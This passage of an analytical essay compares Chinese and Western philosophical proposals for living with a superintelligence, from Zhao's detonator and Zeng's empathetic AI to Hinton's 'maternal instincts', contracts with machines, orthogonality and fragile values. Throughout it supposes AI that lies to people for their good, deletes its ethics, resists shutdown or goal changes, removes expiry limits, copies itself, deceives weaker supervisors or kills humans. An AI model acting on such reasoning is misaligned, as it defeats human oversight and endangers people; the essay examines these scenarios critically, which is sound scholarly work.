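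A superintelligence with Buddhist compassion would care about people whether or not they were related to it, morally good or useful to it. It would also do more for them than one that merely left them alone. But Buddhists trace much suffering to attachment, so a very powerful being that wanted to end people's suffering might try to free them from things they love.

A superintelligence might also deceive people. The *Lotus Sutra*, one of the most revered Buddhist scriptures in East Asia, includes a parable about a rich man whose house is on fire. His children are too absorbed in their games to heed his warnings, so he promises them carts drawn by goats, deer and oxen if they come out. They run outside, and he gives each of them a much finer cart than he promised. The Buddha asks a disciple whether the father was guilty of lying, and the disciple says he was not. Few people would blame the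 father, but a superintelligence might see most human activities as games in a burning house, and feel free to lie to people whenever it thought they would be better off.

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song attributes the relative calm about AI in China mainly to the three traditions' modest view of humanity. She also credits the *Book of Changes*, which she argues has made people used to uncertainty, and the three traditions' teaching that people should examine themselves before blaming anything else.

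Zhao's fear of a super-AI fits badly with her main reason, since he distrusts anthropocentrism as much as anyone in the volume. Gan's alarm fits it even less well, because it comes largely from his Confucian concern for the family. So people can draw on these traditions, reject the idea of human supremacy and still fear a super-AI.

Song's essay also offers a simpler explanation for Chinese philosophers' calm about superintelligence. Many of them, she writes, are not convinced that machines will ever surpass human intelligence, and people who don't expect that to happen will be calm about it whatever they think of humanity's place in nature.

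She also says that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in China as it industrialises. The philosopher of technology Yuk Hui goes further in *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, saying that China's modernisers have enthusiastically embraced technology for the last 150 years as a means of human dominion over everything else. If most Chinese people now share that outlook, ancient humility cannot explain why they are calm. The classics do not always recommend humility either. Xunzi called humans the most precious beings under heaven because they have a sense of what is right as well as the life and awareness of animals. Song's explanation fits Fei Gai best, since she can welcome a superintelligence as one more kind of immortal.

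### From how the strong should behave to how a superintelligence would behave

Mencius told kings how a humane ruler would behave, and most of them ignored him. Qin united China in 221 BC by conquering the other states rather than serving the smaller ones. A superintelligence could likewise know everything these writers thought about the duties of the strong and not care. The main objection to drawing comfort from them is that they described how the strong ought to behave, which gives us no reason to expect a superintelligence to behave that way.

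Mencius also made practical arguments. He told King Xuan that if the king governed humanely, farmers, merchants and travellers would all want to come to his country, and nobody would be able to stop him. That was a good reason for a king, who needed people to farm his land and fight in his army, but a superintelligence might not need anyone.

A better reply is that these traditions contain reasons that a superintelligence could accept as its own. Zhao's super-AI deletes its code of ethics because the code benefits humans and does nothing for the AI. A superintelligence could make the same objection to a rule that human interests always come first. But compassion for the weak is not limited to one species, and it would also protect the superintelligence if a stronger one appeared. Harmony includes the superintelligence as one of the different things that make up the whole. So it would have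 less reason to dismiss these values than a code that benefits only humans.

This reply makes it more likely that a superintelligence would keep such values if it already had them, but does not explain why it would adopt them. Mencius had the same difficulty with King Xuan, who praised his advice and then excused himself by citing weaknesses such as his love of war and money. Mencius reminded him of his pity for the ox and asked why a man whose kindness reached an animal did nothing for his own people, an argument that could only work on someone who had felt that pity.

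### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants engineers to build something like that pity into AI. He raised the idea at a conference in August 2025, which Rogelberg (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with "maternal instincts"*. Hinton thinks people will not be able to dominate machines much cleverer than themselves. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, and this works because evolution made mothers care.

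In an interview published by TMTPost as *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said he expects an AI's care for us to last because, although it could change its own code to stop caring, it would not want to. He compared this to mothers, most of whom would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know it would be bad for the baby. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), Hinton said at a festival in Tenerife that a mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries and still not want to lose the instinct that gets her up. If one AI mother turned against the baby, he expects the others to restrain her.

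This argument from goal preservation opposes Zhao's claim that a super-AI would delete its ethics. An AI that cared about people would judge the deletion partly by its effect on them. But an AI that cared about something else would protect that goal in the same way, so engineers would need to make it care about people before it became powerful. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), researchers have no reliable method for doing this. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton calls the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

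*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tested a small part of the idea in a simulated world. Balogh reasons that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so a "mother" network brings up a "child" network. Simulated people get thirsty and ask for water, which is sometimes poisoned. The child can help them or earn a reward by doing its own task. While the mother is present, it stops the child's harmful actions, and the child learns a measure of which actions are acceptable. After the mother leaves, the child's program blocks any action this measure rates as unacceptable, if an acceptable one is available. In a related experiment that also involved speech, networks with this protection kept learning and did no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

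Balogh also proves that a gentler mechanism, which only makes harmful actions proportionally less attractive, fails once the child's own reward is large enough. The result therefore depends on the block, which keeps the child from harming people however much it would gain. This is closer to Zhao's built-in restraints than to a mother's love. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, which is the part of Hinton's argument that matters most for a superintelligence. Balogh proves separately that a learner whose goal and information take no account of what happens to others develops in exactly the same way whichever of its actions count as harmful, so care has to come from somewhere other than its own goal.

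Even if Hinton's AI mothers are possible, people may not want to be their babies. According to MyBigPlunge's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called this the wrong way to frame the problem and insisted that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Hinton does want more for people than survival. BetaKit reports that one of his slides in Toronto described the AI as wanting humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

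But mothers normally expect their children to grow up, and Hinton's babies never would. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that a good caregiver helps the other person develop their own ability to act, and does not simply produce a result chosen in advance. Drawing on Brian Christian, he warns that powerful AI carers could spoil people. If AI always selected the best option for them, people would have fewer occasions to discover what mattered to them and commit to it, and they could gradually lose the ability to care about anything. Like Zhao, Rousse worries about people whose needs are all met, and on his view a good carer would have to leave them some of the work.

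Maternal love is also partial. A mother usually puts her own baby ahead of other people's, and an AI that felt this way about its makers could be very dangerous to everyone else. Hinton's proposal requires an AI that feels maternal love for the whole species. Confucians accept that love begins with one's own family, but they expect people to extend it to others, as Mencius asked King Xuan to do.

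A grown child might be a better model for a superintelligence than a mother. A mother can overrule her baby for its own good, but a Confucian son may only object to his parents' decisions. People used to running their own lives might reasonably prefer a superintelligence that treats them as a respectful son would to one that treats them as a loving mother would. But engineers who wanted to copy nature would have less to work with, because evolution has done much more to make mothers love their babies than to make grown children look after their parents. That may be why Confucians put so much effort into teaching people to be good sons.

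## Chinese proposals for humans and superintelligence to live together

Anyone who proposes that people live with a superintelligence has to explain why it would keep to the arrangement. It might answer to nobody, whereas a Confucian son who neglected his parents had to answer to relatives and neighbours. Zhao relies on force and on removing reasons to fight, while Zeng Yi hopes the superintelligence will care about people. Others expect it to find people useful, or to honour an agreement with them.

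### Zhao's four conditions

At the end of his chapter, Zhao sets four minimum safety conditions for people and a super-AI to coexist. Both must have a nearly infinite supply of energy, perhaps from efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion. People must install his detonator in case the AI tries to rewrite itself, and must plan for the detonator's failure. Finally, the world must ban any all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

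If everyone obeyed that ban, there would be no super-AI to coexist with. Zhao's conditions make most sense as fallbacks, taken in reverse order. If the ban fails, people still have the detonator, and if the detonator fails, the AI will at least have no need to take their energy.

Abundant energy is the only item on the list that would give a super-AI a reason to leave people alone, and that reason would hold even for an AI with no conscience. But a supply that seems infinite now may seem limited as demand grows. If machines used 2.3 per cent more energy every year, they would use about ten times as much after a century and about ten thousand times as much after four centuries.

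Energy also cannot provide goods that lose their value when everyone has them, such as power and status. Zhao expects people to fight hardest over the best things. He thinks they may destroy themselves in wars over longer lives and enhanced intelligence before any super-AI rules them.

He makes this point about conflict among people, but it applies equally to people and a super-AI. The two could not both have what he calls existential sovereignty, the position of having nobody above you, over the same world, and building more fusion plants would not change that. An AI that wanted as much freedom as possible would want the final say at least over itself. A detonator in its program would deny it that, giving it a motive for conflict that abundant energy could not remove.

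### Tianxia and the limit on technology

Zhao does not expect companies or countries to obey a ban voluntarily. He thinks ethics has very little force once capital, technology and power combine, and that choices that are rational for each party can be irrational for all of them together. A laboratory that stops work on dangerous AI may lose its place to a competitor. He therefore wants a global constitution and a global political system, the *tianxia* system, to enforce it.

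He bases this system on three ideas. "Global internalization" would make the whole world one political unit, so that no country could treat another as an outsider and shift costs or threats onto it. Relational rationality would put reducing mutual harm ahead of each party's gains. "Confucian improvement" would allow one person's position to improve only if everyone else's improved too. Economists usually use a weaker standard, the Pareto improvement, which requires only that a change make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If AI doubled the incomes of the richest tenth and left everyone else as they were, that would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one.

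Zhao needs this stricter rule because he fears that a small class will keep life extension and enhanced intelligence for itself. But the rule cannot work for goods that people value because few have them. Rank is one such good, since a government cannot raise it for everyone as it can income. So even a perfect *tianxia* would leave some of the struggles that worry Zhao most.

*Tianxia* would govern the people who might build a superintelligence, not the superintelligence itself. This is sensible, since inspectors can visit a laboratory and courts can punish its directors. But the system would have to exist before anyone built a superintelligence, and Zhao admits that a good world needs a kind of politics that humans do not yet have. Its inspectors would also need to recognise a self-aware AI, so Qin's complaint that Zhao offers no test for one is more serious here than as an objection to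 Zhao's forecasts. A company could always claim that its system was only a tool. And a world power strong enough to close every other laboratory could run one of its own, so somebody would have to restrain it too.

Zhao bases the ban on *shengsheng*. He distinguishes reason that seeks truth and pursues whatever is technically feasible from reason that seeks the survival of living beings. He argues that people need both, but that the need to survive should limit what they pursue, so nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation. He calls such development a gamble, and even small risks accumulate when gambles are repeated. If each one carried a one per cent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving a hundred would be only about 37 per cent.

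Read strictly, though, the rule forbids a great deal. Zhao dates technology's threat to human existence from 1945, and a world that had obeyed *shengsheng* before then would presumably have stopped work on nuclear weapons. It might also have lost some of the research behind the fusion power he now asks for. Andrei Sakharov, for example, helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and proposed one of the earliest fusion reactors. The rule also doesn't account for dangers that a forbidden technology might have averted, such as an epidemic.

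Zhao could reply that people would give up very little under his ban, because they could still have AI doctors and engineers of any ability, as long as these had no self-awareness. This is a good reply if danger begins with self-awareness. But if a highly capable machine without a self could also be dangerous, the ban would have to cover much more, and people would have to give up much more.

### Zeng's plan for a machine that cares

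Zeng also wants governments to act together. The Macau Post Daily commentary that called superintelligence a "life-like entity" is excerpted from an interview with him by People's Daily commentator Peng Fei. China Daily published the same text in February 2026. In it, Zeng says that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take global cooperation. He wants an effective international institution and would rather developers slowed down than lowered their safety guardrails. This is much more modest than *tianxia*, and the United Nations had already taken a small step towards it in August 2025 by setting up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI.

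But Zeng doubts that rules imposed from outside could constrain a superintelligence. He hopes instead that it would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of his plan. Zeng's co-authors include his colleague Feifei Zhao and Chao Liu, the psychologist who wanted people to negotiate shared values with AI.

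Zeng and colleagues start from the problem that people could not judge the work of a machine much cleverer than themselves. Some researchers hope to solve this by having a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, which still showed much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model might deceive its supervisor undetected, and that a real superintelligence might see no reason to keep learning from a weaker AI.

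One half of their plan is better supervision. Automated tools would look inside an AI to find where its values differ from people's, correct the faults, and explain them in terms people could understand. People would make the final decisions and draw red lines the AI may not cross. The safeguards would change as the AI grew more capable and as human values changed.

The other half of the proposal concerns the AI's own development. Its designers would first give it a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, gathering experiences, recognising what its actions cause and knowing its own abilities. It would then learn to tell itself from others, work out what they think and feel, and care about their interests as if they were its own. Moral intuition would develop from this, followed by moral reasoning. Zeng and colleagues model this process on the evolution of mammals, whose care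 for their young gradually widened to mates, relatives and groups. They want to begin while people can still control AI, much as parents teach a small child.

They explain the need for a self through Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty who summed up his teaching on good and evil in four sentences. Before training, they say, an AI has neither good nor evil in it. Training on human data puts both in, and human feedback tries to teach it which is which. They think this fails because knowing good from evil requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a self can think. They base the last step on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes argued that whoever thinks must exist, which doesn't show that a being needs a sense of self before it can think.

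As evidence, they cite two studies in which artificial agents drew on their own experience to empathise with others, and put others first when their interests conflicted. They call these results initial and give no figures. Even complete success in such tests would show only that designers can build an agent that behaves this way, not that a superintelligence able to rewrite itself would choose to keep doing so.

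An AI that learns about harm from its own experience might misjudge what harms people, because its experience might be very unlike ours. One that people had paused and restarted a thousand times might see no harm in putting a person to sleep for a year. Zeng and colleagues want an AI to treat others as it would like to be treated, but that rule works best between beings who dislike the same things.

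They do not expect a superintelligence to keep conventional human values. They think it would at least want to improve on values that put humans at the centre, and would ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, so people would have to change too. Under their principles, humans respect the privacy of AI and take responsibility for what they create, AI is altruistic and accepts constraints, and both sides trust each other and respect different kinds of intelligence. They say a superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people if both sides managed this, but that there is no guarantee, and that failure on either side would mean failure overall.

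### Whether a machine should have a self

Zeng's plan is partly an answer to the deletion argument, because a machine that acquired its concern for others along with its self would have no reason to treat that concern as a virus. Zhao, however, thinks that self-awareness is what makes AI dangerous and that a machine is unlikely to develop it unless scientists implant it, which is what Zeng and colleagues want to do. Zeng thinks that a superintelligence may become self-aware anyway, and that it had better learn empathy first. Zeng's plan creates an avoidable danger if machines become self-aware only when people make them so. But if self-awareness can arise without anyone intending it, a ban on building it will not be enough, and Zhao's approach would leave the machine with no reason to care about us.

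The order of Zeng's steps makes the risk worse, because the machine needs a sense of self before it can develop empathy. If the work stopped between the two steps, or if a competitor copied the first and skipped the second to save time, the result would be much like Zhao's super-AI, with interests of its own and no concern for anyone else's. Zeng's group would still have outside supervision as a second defence, but it expects supervision to weaken as the machine becomes more capable.

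Both men seem to assume that only a machine with a self could be good or bad in any way that matters. Zhao therefore thinks people can control any machine without a self, and Zeng's group thinks such a machine could never be truly moral. But an AI could reliably rank people's safety above its other tasks without being aware of itself. Even if it didn't deserve moral praise, it could be much safer than a machine that had neither a self nor priorities, or a self-aware one whose empathy had failed to develop.

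### Separate places and mutual need

Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, also concludes that a superintelligence would need something like a self, because it would otherwise lack common sense. Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that goes to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same trolley, so the robot pulls out both, and the bomb explodes. Its successor tries to work out every consequence of pulling the trolley, including the effect on the colour of the walls, and is still calculating when the bomb goes off. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is sorting them.

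Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia argues that people avoid this trap because they have bodies with needs, so some things matter to them and most do not. He would give AI a body that can break down and that it must work to maintain. The AI would then develop its own values, which people could not simply write in. Developers would have to replace the goal of "value alignment" with "value symbiosis", a relation in which machines and people benefit from each other and recognise each other's worth.

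This proposal explains why a self-aware AI would have interests of its own, which the deletion argument did not. A machine that must maintain its body would want energy, spare parts and protection from anyone who might switch it off. Xia accepts that its values might be hostile to people, so he needs rules for living with it.

Xia would keep machines and people in separate niches so that both benefit. In ecology, two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely, because one will outcompete the other. Designers could therefore make machines prefer deserts and leave the plains to people. Machines could also carry bricks, sweep floors and tighten screws while people write poems, paint and do philosophy. Each side would also keep skills that the other lacked, so people might, for example, generate the electricity that the machines run on. Xia adds that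 a superintelligence must not control the production of every resource or become a more general intelligence than humans, since it would then no longer depend on them.

The division of labour looks odd now that AI writes poems more easily than it tightens screws, but the restriction on ability is a bigger problem. A machine less general than humans would hardly be a superintelligence, and a real superintelligence could learn to run a power station. Separate niches would not contain it either, because species expand into new niches whenever they can. Humans began as tropical animals and used clothes and fire to live in the Arctic.

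Even a lasting symbiosis might not be one that people want. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They have thrived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside them.

Xia knows that shared interests are not enough, since people have fought many wars over religion and ideology, so he also wants machines and people to recognise each other's aims, values and identities as worthwhile in themselves. Such recognition requires some common ground. For example, to honour someone as a poet, you have to belong to a culture that values writing poems. Xia would therefore give machines the capacity for empathy and a vulnerable body, in the hope that they and humans would come to share a world. He calls this "trans-subjectivity", a term Zhao coined for understanding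 between different cultures.

A shared sense of vulnerability might well help a machine understand why people fear death, but it would not guarantee that the machine treats them well. Many people who have burned villages were vulnerable themselves and understood the harm they were doing. Xia acknowledges that his solution has limits. He describes an "innovation-risk spiral", in which each invention that solves one problem creates another, and he thinks even a successful symbiosis might lead people to degenerate or become obsolete. He leaves readers to choose between halting innovation and accepting the spiral.

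### Whether sharing the world would pay

In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (2023), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University also hope for mutual benefit. They think only two kinds of society are possible once a super-AI appears. In a "single-intelligence society", each new kind of advanced mind destroys and replaces the old one, so the relation is zero-sum. In a society of several intelligences, cooperation produces more than either side could have alone. They imagine as many as nine kinds of intelligent being in such a society, including enhanced humans, robots, swarms and purely virtual minds.

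These proposals appeal to evolution and game theory but do not work out what each side would gain. To see why that matters, suppose that everything the two sides could use is worth 100, and that a superintelligence would use up 3 in defeating people, leaving it with 97. If people can add 5 by working with it, there is 105 to share, and it does better to keep the peace as long as people take less than 8. But as it grows stronger, it would use up less in winning, and people would have less to add. Once it could win without using up anything and people added nothing, anything they kept would be a loss to it. Whether the game is zero-sum therefore depends on how much a fight would use up and how much people can add, and people cannot make it positive-sum just by deciding to cooperate.

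Wang and Ma would therefore have to rely on the machine's values, which some of their measures address. They want engineers to give AI compassion as early as possible, along with human wisdom and consciousness. They also want people to stop demanding that AI only obey, and to guide its development instead of blocking it.

They would recognise a self-aware AI as having moral standing. Their argument uses John Searle's account of social facts such as money and marriage, which exist because people collectively accept them. They argue that humans acquired moral standing by declaring that they had it, and that a self-aware AI could do the same. But in Searle's account a declaration works only if others accept it, so a man does not become president by announcing that he is. If moral standing comes from declarations, then people's standing in a world of superintelligences would depend on whether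 the superintelligences accepted it.

### Machines that expire

Zeng, Xia, and Wang and Ma all want people and AI to adjust to each other. Sun and Wang show how that could go wrong. They warn of a "reverse value alignment", in which people come to trust AI so much that they use it to correct their own values. This could happen without the AI intending anything. Some people already phrase their questions to suit a program. Sun and Wang compare this to Hegel's master, who becomes unable to manage without the servant he orders about.

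This is a problem for Zeng's group, because it might be hard to tell whether human values are changing alongside an AI's or giving way to them. People's agreement to the change would not settle which had happened, since the AI might already have shaped their judgement. A better sign that the values were changing together would be that people still sometimes refuse what the AI proposes, and that the AI gives way when they do.

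Sun and Wang say their two subjects are equal only at the level of ideas. More practically, they propose making machines finite. They think people frighten themselves by designing AI with the unlimited life and power that humans wish for. Human values grew out of short and fragile lives, so a machine that never stopped working would be unlikely to share them. Sun and Wang would build in a function that gradually reduces an AI's performance until it stops working, and would cap its abilities, computing power, data and influence on society.

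Limits like these could make today's systems easier to manage, but a superintelligence might remove its expiry date, as Zhao's super-AI does with its code of ethics, or copy itself to a machine without one. If it could do neither, it might hurry to get what it wanted before the date arrived. The proposal also fits badly with the idea of two subjects in balance, because a superintelligence would be unlikely to regard people as equals if they set a date for its death and set none for themselves.

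### Contracts with a superintelligence

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who defended the reality of superintelligence, and colleagues propose a contract that humans and artificial superintelligence (ASI) could both revise (*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, 2026). People who refused to have AI enhance their minds would live in reserves, and each of them would have the same weight in amending the contract as a superintelligence.

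Yang and colleagues defend equal votes on practical grounds. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a command from people too weak to enforce it.

An "ethicist AI" would maintain the contract. It would map people's moral judgements to see where they agree, as they largely do about theft, and where they form separate camps, as they do about abortion. It would leave the camps separate and look for compromises in which no party could do better by changing only its own conduct. It would also regularly test the contract against imagined crises, such as the world running out of resources. If it found a flaw, it would call everyone together to renegotiate.

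The group also describes how an ordinary AI would raise a problem. The AI would compare its predictions with those of a reference model and, when the accumulated gap passed a threshold, stop and look for a conflict between its instructions. If one rule required an action and another forbade it, the AI would mark the action as both required and forbidden and set it aside, so that the contradiction did not spread through its reasoning. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would then settle the conflict, and its ruling would become a new rule. This is a sensible procedure for a hospital's AI that must both save a life and protect a patient's privacy.

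It is much less clear that a superintelligence would accept the proposal. The human committee has the final word, so the machine's equal vote would have no effect in the hardest cases. An equal vote is also hard to define. If every copy of a superintelligence had a vote, it could win any ballot by copying itself. If all the copies shared one vote, billions of people could overrule it whenever they liked, and it might see the result as another command.

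Equality may explain why a superintelligence would have no reason to obey a weaker party's commands, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence would make a contract with a weaker party. Yang and colleagues discuss Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". They admit that people might sign a contract and then find that the other side could reinterpret every line, but they reply that the point of a contract is that both sides can keep revising it.

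Zhang Xiaoyu, a writer known for his books on technology and civilisation, proposes a "civilization contract" that would get its force from the succession of intelligences. Roughly, he argues that a superintelligence that had overtaken people could expect a stronger intelligence to overtake it in turn. It would then be as helpless as people are now, and would want its successor to spare it. Sparing people would set a precedent for this, whereas destroying them would confirm that the strong may discard those who came before them. The successor would have reason to follow the better precedent because it would have a successor of its own.

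Pensions work in a similar way. Workers pay for retirees, who can do nothing for them in return, because they expect the next generation to do the same for them. The system works as long as each generation can see that the last one paid, and as long as nobody expects to be the final generation.

Keeping people alive would take some of a superintelligence's resources, even if only a tiny share of the sun's energy, so the contract has to be worth more to it than those resources. Suppose that keeping people would take a millionth of everything the machine valued, that there was a one in ten chance of a stronger successor appearing, and that a record of sparing people would add one in a thousand to the chance that the successor spared the machine. Keeping the contract would then be worth one ten-thousandth of everything the machine valued, a hundred times what it gave up. The precedent could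 therefore justify the contract even if it had only a small influence on the successor.

A first superintelligence might reasonably think that no stranger would ever have it at its mercy, because it could prevent rivals from building a successor or replace itself with an improved version that kept its goals. The chain could also break from the other end. An intelligence that was sure of being the last would gain nothing by sparing its predecessor. The predecessor, foreseeing this, would expect no mercy whatever it did and so would have no reason to be merciful, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier intelligence back to the first. Uncertainty about which intelligence would be last would stop this, as similar uncertainty does with pensions, but a superintelligence that had approached the physical limits of computation might be fairly sure that nothing stronger was coming.

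It would also have no precedent to follow. People have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, including some of their evolutionary relatives, and nothing has yet punished them for it. The first superintelligence would be starting the custom without evidence that its successors would continue it.

Even if it did start one, it would have reason to grant people only what it wanted for itself. An AI might be content for its successor to switch it off and archive a copy. It could then kill all humans, carefully store our genomes and libraries, and believe it had kept its side of the contract.

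## The Western account: fragile values and an indifferent superintelligence

A superintelligence that archived our genomes to keep a contract would at least have considered what it owed us. Western writers on AI safety mostly fear one that never considers this, because its goals don't include people. Most of their argument comes from two short papers, one by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and one by Bostrom, and from a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about superintelligence.

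### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that people readily project their own motives onto other minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, the old pulp science fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists assumed that a creature with an entirely different evolutionary history would be attracted to human women. Bostrom thinks people would make the same mistake if they expected a superintelligence to be curious, humble or benevolent because wise people are.

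An alien would have evolved, so it would probably want food and safety, and perhaps a good reputation among its neighbours, but an AI need not want any of these. Bostrom imagines AIs whose only final goal, the thing they want for its own sake, is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand could be a better engineer than any human. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a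 very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

Bostrom separates this kind of skill from good sense with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around his preference. Bostrom gives a similar answer to moral realists who think a fully rational mind would act on moral truths. He argues that a machine might lack the faculty that grasps those truths and still plan superbly.

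In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first claims that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need more computing power than any real machine could have. He also argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals.

None of this makes an indifferent superintelligence likely. The thesis is equally compatible with one devoted to human welfare, and Bostrom thinks people might build one if they deliberately tried. He adds that a machine that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build. That claim was more plausible in 2012 than it is now, because developers now train their most capable systems on human writing, and it would be quite hard to make one of these care only about pi.

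### What a chess robot would want

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do a great deal of harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a published talk on the paper, he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Extra computers would help it play better, so it has a reason to break into other people's. Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers designed it very carefully.

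Hinton's hope for AI mothers depends on goal preservation, which would also make the robot refuse to be rewritten to prefer draughts. Omohundro's own example is an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. He doubted that developers could keep such a machine from altering itself in other ways. If they locked its code, it might write a new layer of software on top of the locked code. If they made it averse to changing itself, it might build a second machine to do what it would not.

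Omohundro and Bostrom both admit exceptions to the claim that an AI would resist changes to its goals. An AI might adopt a real desire for revenge so that others would believe its threats and leave it alone. It might delete a part of its goals that took up a lot of memory and was very unlikely to matter. Bostrom also considers an agent that wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as one moved by compassion. This last exception may be broader than it looks. Some people who do not much like children decide to have one partly because they expect to love their own for its own sake. An AI with a similar wish would welcome some changes to its goals.

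Goal preservation is one case of instrumental convergence, in which agents with different goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom's other cases are survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would appear unless designers counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. Most adults, for example, have good reason to fill in a tax return whatever their other goals, but they don't feel an urge to do it.

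An AI with a modest goal could still seek vast resources. Suppose it wanted exactly 32 paperclips. Bostrom points out that once it had made them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would make it only slightly more certain, but if it gave up nothing by using the resources this way, it would go on checking. An AI that cared only about one small region of space might likewise mine distant stars for material to defend that region.

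Bostrom places limits on these claims that popular versions of the argument often omit. An agent that cannot gather resources easily may not find it worth the effort. An agent that faces rivals of similar power has strategic problems that he says nobody yet understands well. He is most confident in his predictions about a superintelligence with no serious opposition, which he calls a singleton.

### The missing digit

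If a superintelligence could have any goal, people might try to give it their own. But Yudkowsky thinks human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by human values with one part missing could be worth almost nothing to humans. *Complexity of value*, an online reference entry, compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

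The entry distinguishes fragility from complexity, the claim that a few simple rules could not sum up everything people care about. A forest is complex but not fragile, because it can lose any one of its trees and stay much the same. To show that human values are fragile, Yudkowsky therefore needs examples of single values whose loss would spoil all the others.

The best known of these, in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would find the best experience it could and replay it forever. Another imagined mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it has. He also describes a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he is not sure such a mind is possible. *In Praise of Boredom* names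 sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities he would put first on such a list.

Some people find this worry parochial, saying that a galaxy full of beings quite unlike us, who found their own lives worthwhile, would be no tragedy. Yudkowsky agrees and says he hopes for such a future. But the wish for a strange and varied universe is itself a human value, and an AI that wanted only paperclips would not share it. He has a similar answer for people who expect a superintelligence to notice that its goals are wrong and rewrite them. The AI could judge its goals wrong only by some standard, and not every possible mind has the standards by which we would condemn a universe of paperclips.

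Readers argued about this in the comments, which appear under the title *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One of them brought up Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and judged positions using about 8,000 features. The reader argued that engineers could discard all of these features and work out an equivalent set, as long as they knew that the aim was to win at chess. Human values might be just as replaceable if we knew what evolution had made them for. Another reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved those features for their own sake, it would have lost everything it cared about, however many games the new version won. The second reader has the stronger argument. Friendship probably helped our ancestors leave descendants, but few people would give up their friends for a more efficient way to do that.

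A third reader makes a stronger objection, that a slightly wrong goal ruins everything only if a single agent can pursue it relentlessly and nobody can stop it. People already disagree about values, but this doesn't make the world worthless, because no one person's values determine everything in it. In a society of many powerful agents, a mind that wanted to relive one perfect afternoon forever might get only a small part of the world to do it in.

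Fragility also concerns how much the future would be worth, which is a separate question from whether an AI would kill anyone. A mind with every human value except boredom would presumably still be very reluctant to murder people. For fragile values to lead to human extinction, the AI's values would have to be much further from ours than that, or it would have to care about something that resembles human welfare but diverges from it under pressure.

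### How indifference would kill people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers the first of these, an AI that gives no weight to people or any other conscious life. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

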